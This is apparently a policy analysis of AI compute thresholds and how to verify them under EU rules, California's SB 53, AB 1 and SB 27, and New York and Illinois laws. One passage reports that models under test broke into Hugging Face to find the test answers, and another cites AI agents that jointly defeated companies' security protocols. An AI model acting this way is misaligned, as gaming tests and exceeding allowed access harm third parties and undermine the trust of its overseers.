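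Nobody has shown that auditors can estimate a single model's compute to within 6 per cent. If they could, an audit would leave doubt only about estimates between roughly 9.4 × 10^24 and 1.06 × 10^25, a much narrower band than the Commission's 30 per cent margin leaves.

### Counting operations on the chip

Chips could also count their own operations. Ansari reports that the H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, memory use and power. A developer that reads them can use a measured utilisation rate instead of an assumed one, which should improve its own compute estimate.

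The counters are less convincing as proof, because Nvidia built them for finding faults and the company that runs the chips can access them through ordinary control software. Ansari therefore considers them suitable mainly for domestic regulation where companies cooperate.

A counter that outsiders can trust would need protected hardware. One design that Ansari reviews spreads 10,000 small security circuits over a chip, taking up less than 1 per cent of its area. Another puts a separate processor in a sealed case next to the AI chip to monitor everything that goes in and out. Ansari says such metering still needs research, and cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that the chips would take another four years to become widespread enough. If chipmakers had begun when Ansari's paper appeared in April 2026, the system would be ready between late 2031 and 2034.

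The H100 also has a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents even the chip's owner cannot read or change. In principle, it could certify that a training run stayed under a threshold without revealing the model's design or data. The implementations Ansari reviewed did not yet work across several chips, and a large training run uses thousands.

Even a perfect counter would include work that the Commission excludes from the legal total, such as safety tests and failed experiments. Someone would still have to decide which operations belong to which model.

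One research idea that addresses part of this problem is for the developer to save copies of the model's parameters at intervals during training and record the data used in between. A verifier could then rerun the training between a few of these copies and confirm that each leads to the next. This would tie the computation to a particular model, but Ansari considers the method too immature for regulators to use.

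In 2024, Heim and Koessler had recommended a simpler total that counted only pre-training, partly because developers and their customers fine-tune the same model many times and would have to measure again each time. A single long run on one cluster is also easier for an outsider to check than a series of later jobs. Legislators chose to count the later training as well. That choice seems correct because reinforcement learning now uses so much compute, but it makes the total harder to verify.

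### Trade secrets and small firms

Every check that goes beyond public information exposes something a developer would prefer to keep private. The EU has fairly detailed safeguards. Experts who evaluate a model for the Commission must commit to confidentiality, and when judging their independence, the Commission must consider any contracts they had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months.

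If a provider could be fined, it may see the file in its case, which could contain other companies' documents. The Commission normally shows the full versions only to named outside lawyers and experts, who may not share them with their client. A developer's compute figure could therefore reach a rival's lawyers and experts without reaching the rival itself. In New York, developers may redact trade secrets from their transparency reports if they justify the redactions and keep records, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

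The burden on small firms depends heavily on the method. Illinois requires audits only from companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The audits were still controversial, and Capitol News Illinois names TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, among those with concerns. Logging every job would be a lot of work for a start-up with a dozen engineers, but one far below a threshold could show its cloud bills instead. Metering hardware would spread the cost most widely, because it would be in every chip of that type, including those bought by hospitals and universities that never train a large model.

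Companies that build on large open-weight models would probably gain the most from a cheap form of proof. An auditor could examine Alibaba's logs in confidence and state only whether Qwen's training took more than 10^26 operations. Airbnb would get its answer without Alibaba having to reveal the total. But no American state requires Alibaba to commission such a statement, and California has not said it would accept one.

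## Late 2026: the dispute over 10^25 or 10^26

In early December 2026, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic wrote that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. California, New York and Illinois had all chosen 10^26 to identify the most advanced developers. If a leading company can advance the frontier with less compute than that, some of the models that legislators had in mind fall below the threshold.

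McCandlish did not give a figure for each model. "Less than 10^26" could mean 9.5 × 10^25 or 10^24, so the statement does not show which models are above the European threshold of 10^25. A model that advanced the frontier in 2026 seems likely to have exceeded that threshold.

McCandlish also did not explain how Anthropic had counted compute, which matters for any model close to 10^26. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. If he meant pre-training alone, a model at 7 × 10^25 would pass 10^26 once later training added 43 per cent. Later training added an estimated 20 per cent or so for DeepSeek-R1, but developers' use of reinforcement learning was growing very fast. Compute can also accumulate over successive versions of one model. If a base model used 7 × 10^25 and each of three later rounds of training added 1.1 × 10^25, the total would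 be 1.03 × 10^26, and only the third version would be above the threshold.

The statement is still plausible. Epoch AI estimated that Grok-3, the largest model in its mid-2025 data, used 4.6 × 10^26 in February 2025. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance every nine months, matching Grok-3 in December 2026 would take only about 8.5 × 10^25. Outsiders would probably have overestimated the compute used for the Claude models, because estimates based on test scores are too high for developers with unusually efficient methods. Anthropic has an interest in making the statement, since it wants Congress to adopt a lower threshold, but it was also admitting that the American thresholds do not cover most of its own recent models.

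### What SB 53 still requires

Anthropic is very probably still a frontier developer in California. A company becomes one by training, or beginning to train, a single model above 10^26, and the definition has no provision ending that status if its later models are smaller. Epoch AI's central estimate for Claude Opus 4, from 2025, was 1.5 × 10^26. The word "most" also allows for a larger model in 2026.

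According to the California Assembly's analysis of SB 53, some duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents, then apply to the whole company. But the statute limits most of these duties to "frontier models", meaning those above 10^26. It defines catastrophic risk as a risk from such a model, and a large developer's safety framework has to cover only such models.

Suppose a large frontier developer releases two models, one trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and the other with 1.2 × 10^26. It owes a transparency report only for the second, even if the first is more capable. It probably would not have to report losing control of the first model either. The public would get the same information about the first model only if the developer chose to publish it.

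A developer whose models have all stayed below 10^26 has no obligations under SB 53, however advanced those models are. In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature anticipated that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. McCandlish's statement points to a different gap, because it concerns a large company's models at the frontier.

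A threshold of 10^25 would cover both models in the example. The first, at 8 × 10^25, would reach 10^26 with an extra 25 per cent of computation, perhaps from synthetic data, but its developer would have to leave out seven eighths of the computation to get down to 10^25. The lower threshold therefore gives the leading developers a clearer answer. The close cases would instead be smaller companies' models around 10^25.

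### The Hugging Face intrusion and California's November report

California was already reconsidering SB 53 because of safety incidents such as the intrusion at Hugging Face. The intrusion happened in late July 2026, according to the California Assembly, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two advanced models with their usual safety restrictions reduced or switched off. The models had inferred that the answers to the test might be on Hugging Face.

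It is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report this. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), a page introducing a bill to strengthen SB 53, says the same of every incident in the past year, and that much of what the public knows comes from voluntary reports. The doubt is only partly about compute. Even for a model above 10^26, SB 53 mostly limits reportable incidents to those that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, or in which a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An intrusion that injures nobody could fall outside all of these. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would extend the reporting duty to more models but would not make this kind of incident reportable.

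In September, Governor Newsom of California issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Its recitals refer to AI agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat companies' security protocols, and to people who had apparently tried to make biological weapons with AI products. The order led to *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report by the state's Government Operations Agency, which the governor's office released on 18 November. Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich advised on the report as outside experts.

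The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the recommendations. The state would set baseline safety standards, and companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident and maintain verified ways to shut down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and it could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input.

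The summary says that "all AI companies must follow" the baseline standards. Taken literally, this would mean companies no longer had to work out whether they were above a threshold, but they would face the harder question of whether they were AI companies. A bank with its own fraud-detection model might be one. The bills that followed the report did not go that far. In *RTFB*, a blogger's reading of two of these bills, Mowshowitz (2026) says that they implement the report's recommendations and in places go beyond them, but place meaningful restrictions only on frontier laboratories.

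The proposed independent testing during training could help measure compute, because an evaluator could check the chip logs during the run instead of reconstructing them years later. But, like the Illinois audits, the testing would probably not reach a company that wrongly believes it is below the threshold.

### Anthropic's proposal and Sacks's objection

By mid-October 2026, a federal AI safety bill written by Anthropic was circulating in Congress. Anthropic proposed covering large developers' models from 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the three state laws. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued on X that the bill as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", though he accepted that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)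 reproduces his post.

Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that smaller firms and independent developers would face costs that well-funded laboratories can absorb more easily. The rules could then favour established companies, including the one that proposed them.

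This argument depends largely on the word "eventually", and Sacks has a point about cost. If computation kept getting cheaper at its long-run rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP, which cost about $10 million in early 2024, would cost about $1 million by early 2031, an amount many start-ups could afford.

"Most of Silicon Valley" is still an exaggeration for the next few years. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. At the mid-2025 ratio of nearly three models per developer, those models would come from about 60 developers worldwide, up from 12. Some of the 60 would be start-ups, but Silicon Valley has thousands of technology companies.

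Many of these developers would already face the European threshold. A start-up that offers a general-purpose model above 10^25 in the EU must notify the Commission, whatever Congress decides. An American threshold at the same level would add duties for that company, but the company could use much the same compute estimate to determine whether each law covers it.

The forecast leaves out companies that fine-tune open-weight models, and the objection is stronger for them. If a lower threshold kept SB 53's wording, far more of these companies would be unsure whether the original developer's compute counts toward their total. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If that compute counts, a start-up that fine-tuned the model on a few thousand customer emails would have a model above 10^25 but below 10^26.

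A threshold of 10^25 would also make it harder to rule out a base model by its size. A model with 30 billion active parameters could hardly reach 10^26 through pre-training, but it needs only 56 trillion tokens to reach 10^25. At least one developer has trained a small model on 36 trillion tokens, and a model with 46 billion active parameters would reach 10^25 with that much data. A start-up could therefore be almost sure that a mid-sized base model is below 10^26, but would often need the original developer's figures to tell whether it is below 10^25. The simplest remedy is to count only the compute that a company used itself, or to adopt a rule like Europe's one-third rule. Raising the threshold back to 10^26 would also help these start-ups, but would again leave out the models McCandlish described.

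### Are leading models at 10^27?

EconoTimes puts leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, which would make the proposed threshold a hundred times too low to mark the frontier. The best available check is to project Epoch AI's earlier estimates forward. If the largest training run grew 4.6-fold a year from Grok-3, as in Epoch AI's forecast, it would have reached about 7.5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. With Heim and Koessler's fourfold growth, it would have reached about 5.8 × 10^27.

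For the very largest runs, 10^27 is plausible and may be too low, but this is a projection from a single model, and growth may have slowed since.

The figure of 10^27 is misleading for leading models in general, because by McCandlish's account some models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than a tenth of that compute. If one of them used 8 × 10^25, a threshold of 10^25 was an eighth of what a frontier model needed, not a hundredth. The compute used by the most capable models now seems to vary by perhaps a factor of ten or more. A threshold low enough to cover all of them will also cover some companies that are well behind, and raising it enough to exempt every start-up will exempt some leading models too. A second condition, based on company size, is the obvious way to separate the two groups.

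### Revenue or research spending

SB 53 sets a revenue threshold of $500 million for its heavier duties. Bauer-Kahan's bill, AB 1 (the ASSURE Act), uses spending instead. According to Bauer-Kahan, its strongest requirements apply only to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Mowshowitz reports that the bill also lowers the compute threshold to 10^25.

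Either condition would spare most start-ups the expensive duties. A company that trains one model at 2 × 10^25 FLOP for about $20 million at 2024 prices, and spends another $20 million on researchers and experiments, is far below both. It would still be a frontier developer under AB 1, and some requirements apply to all frontier developers. If these include the bill's new reporting deadlines, a small firm would have to tell the government about a critical incident within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives are at imminent risk. Sacks's objection is therefore much weaker for the expensive duties, but still has some merit for the lighter ones. A legislature could fully address it by applying the 10^25 threshold only to large developers and keeping 10^26 for everyone else.

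Spending identifies AI developers better than revenue does. Airbnb would spend far less than $100 million fine-tuning a customer-service chatbot, so it could at most have the lighter duties under AB 1. A laboratory that has raised a lot of money and sold almost nothing can avoid SB 53's heavier duties but could still be subject to AB 1's.

Research spending is harder to establish than revenue because a company has to decide which staff time and chip use went to frontier models. An engineer may work on both a new training method and the company's app in one day, and the company may use the same chips to serve customers and run experiments. If pay includes shares in a private company, someone also has to value them.

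This difficulty will matter more as computation gets cheaper. Training runs above 10^25 will become common, and the dollar condition will increasingly determine which companies have the heavy duties. A company would then know from its training plan that it was a frontier developer, but would need its accountants to work out whether it was a large frontier developer.

### Where California's bills draw the line

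Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 on 7 December 2026. On the same day, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would slow down the largest developers. The main part of SB 27 covers a "very large frontier developer". According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), this means a company that has trained at least one model above 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past 12 months, counting compute and staff pay.

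The table applies the law in force and the two bills to four hypothetical developers.

| Developer | Largest model | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI research spending | SB 53 | AB 1 | SB 27's main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 2 × 10^25 | $20 million | $40 million | Not covered | Lighter duties | Do not apply |
| Laboratory with few sales | 1.5 × 10^26 | $50 million | $150 million | Lighter duties | All duties | Do not apply |
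| Leading developer with efficient models | 8 × 10^25 | $5 billion | $3 billion | Not covered | All duties | Apply |
| Rich developer with only small models | 9 × 10^24 | $5 billion | $3 billion | Not covered | Not covered | Do not apply |

McCandlish's statement brings the third developer to mind, although Anthropic itself has probably passed 10^26 at least once. The law in force does not cover the third developer at all, but both bills would.

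SB 27 would cover very few companies, so Sacks's concern about start-ups hardly applies to it. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill targets the five fastest-moving laboratories. Its $1 billion spending condition almost entirely determines which companies are covered. At 2024 prices, that sum would pay for nearly a hundred runs of 10^25 FLOP, so any company that spends this much on frontier research will almost certainly have a model above the threshold.

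A fast-growing company could still be unsure when it will be covered, because the 12-month window moves. If it spent $60 million a month throughout 2026 and $120 million a month from January 2027, its 12-month total would rise from $960 million at the end of April to $1.02 billion at the end of May. The company could predict this fairly well from its budget, but delaying one large purchase of computing time might postpone the date.

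### Two limits built on 10^25

SB 27 also defines the frontier models its restrictions cover as those above 10^25, and the choice of number matters more here. From 1 April 2027, the bill would cap the share of computing power that a very large developer may use for frontier research. It would also make the developer wait before using a new frontier model internally to speed up that research.

Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, the Secure AI Project, but they worry most that companies will do their research with models below the threshold. The waiting period would not apply to such a model, so a company could use it as soon as training finished. They think algorithms are probably improving fast enough for a new model just under 10^25 to beat the older, larger models a company could still use during a wait of several months.

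If they are right, Heim and Koessler's argument that a compute threshold is hard to game is weaker. Cutting compute does make a model worse if the methods stay the same, but a company subject to the waiting period would compare a small new model with a large old one, and the small one may be better. McCandlish's statement makes this worry more credible because it shows how much a leading developer can do with less compute than legislators expected. It does not show that 10^25 is enough for a frontier model, since the ones he described could have used nine times that.

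The threshold also affects the spending test. According to Lifland and colleagues, the $1 billion test counts only spending on research on models above 10^25, so a company could move research to smaller models and drop out of the category. They recommend removing or revising the exemption. Removing it would simplify the rules for the largest developers, who would no longer need to check whether each model was above 10^25. But the waiting period might then apply to a tiny model that sorts error messages. A much lower threshold for these few companies, perhaps 10^23, would avoid that and still leave little room for evasion.

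The cap on research raises another counting problem because it depends on a share of a company's total operations. Lifland and colleagues report that each developer may choose how to measure operations, so it can choose the method and assign its chips to minimize research's share. Suppose a company uses 10,000 H100s for research and 10,000 to serve customers. If it counts every chip at the same speed, research takes half of the total. If it counts the research chips at their 16-bit speed and the others at their 8-bit speed, which is twice as high, research takes only a third. Developers with many kinds of chip have the most room for such choices.

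Companies would have to report each month how they divide their computing power among research, risk reduction and serving customers, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Lifland and colleagues note that independent checks of these reports would begin only on 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Until then, the state would have no power to audit them.

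Even a company that is nearly certain SB 27 covers it can be unable to plan, because the bill as introduced leaves blank the percentage for the cap and the length of the waiting period. Focal News reports that California's Office of Emergency Services would adjust the caps every quarter. For a laboratory deciding in January how many chips to rent for the year, the size of the cap matters far more than whether the threshold is 10^25 or 10^26.

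### State thresholds and a federal draft

California's legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supports SB 27 and related bills. Bonta has also sued OpenAI, claiming that it did not adequately secure and monitor its models during the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, replaces Newsom in January, so Newsom will not be the one to sign or veto the bills.

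If AB 1 passes, California's threshold will match the EU's 10^25, while New York and Illinois stay at 10^26. A developer at 5 × 10^25 would then be a frontier developer in California but not in the other two states. The California and EU thresholds would still differ, because California's would probably still count integer operations and the EU's would still be a presumption that a provider can contest.

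Congress could suspend much of this through the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft. For three years after enactment, it would override state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Newsweek reports that nobody has formally introduced the draft and that it might conflict with some of the testing and control rules in California's bills. The next Congress begins on 3 January.

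Under the draft, a company near either threshold would also have to work out which of its duties regulate development, and estimating compute would not settle that. A limit on how a laboratory uses its chips for research clearly regulates development, but a duty to report an incident involving a model already on sale may not. If California lowered its threshold in 2027 and Congress then passed the draft as written, a developer at 5 × 10^25 operations could gain duties, lose some of them within months, and regain them three years later without training another model.
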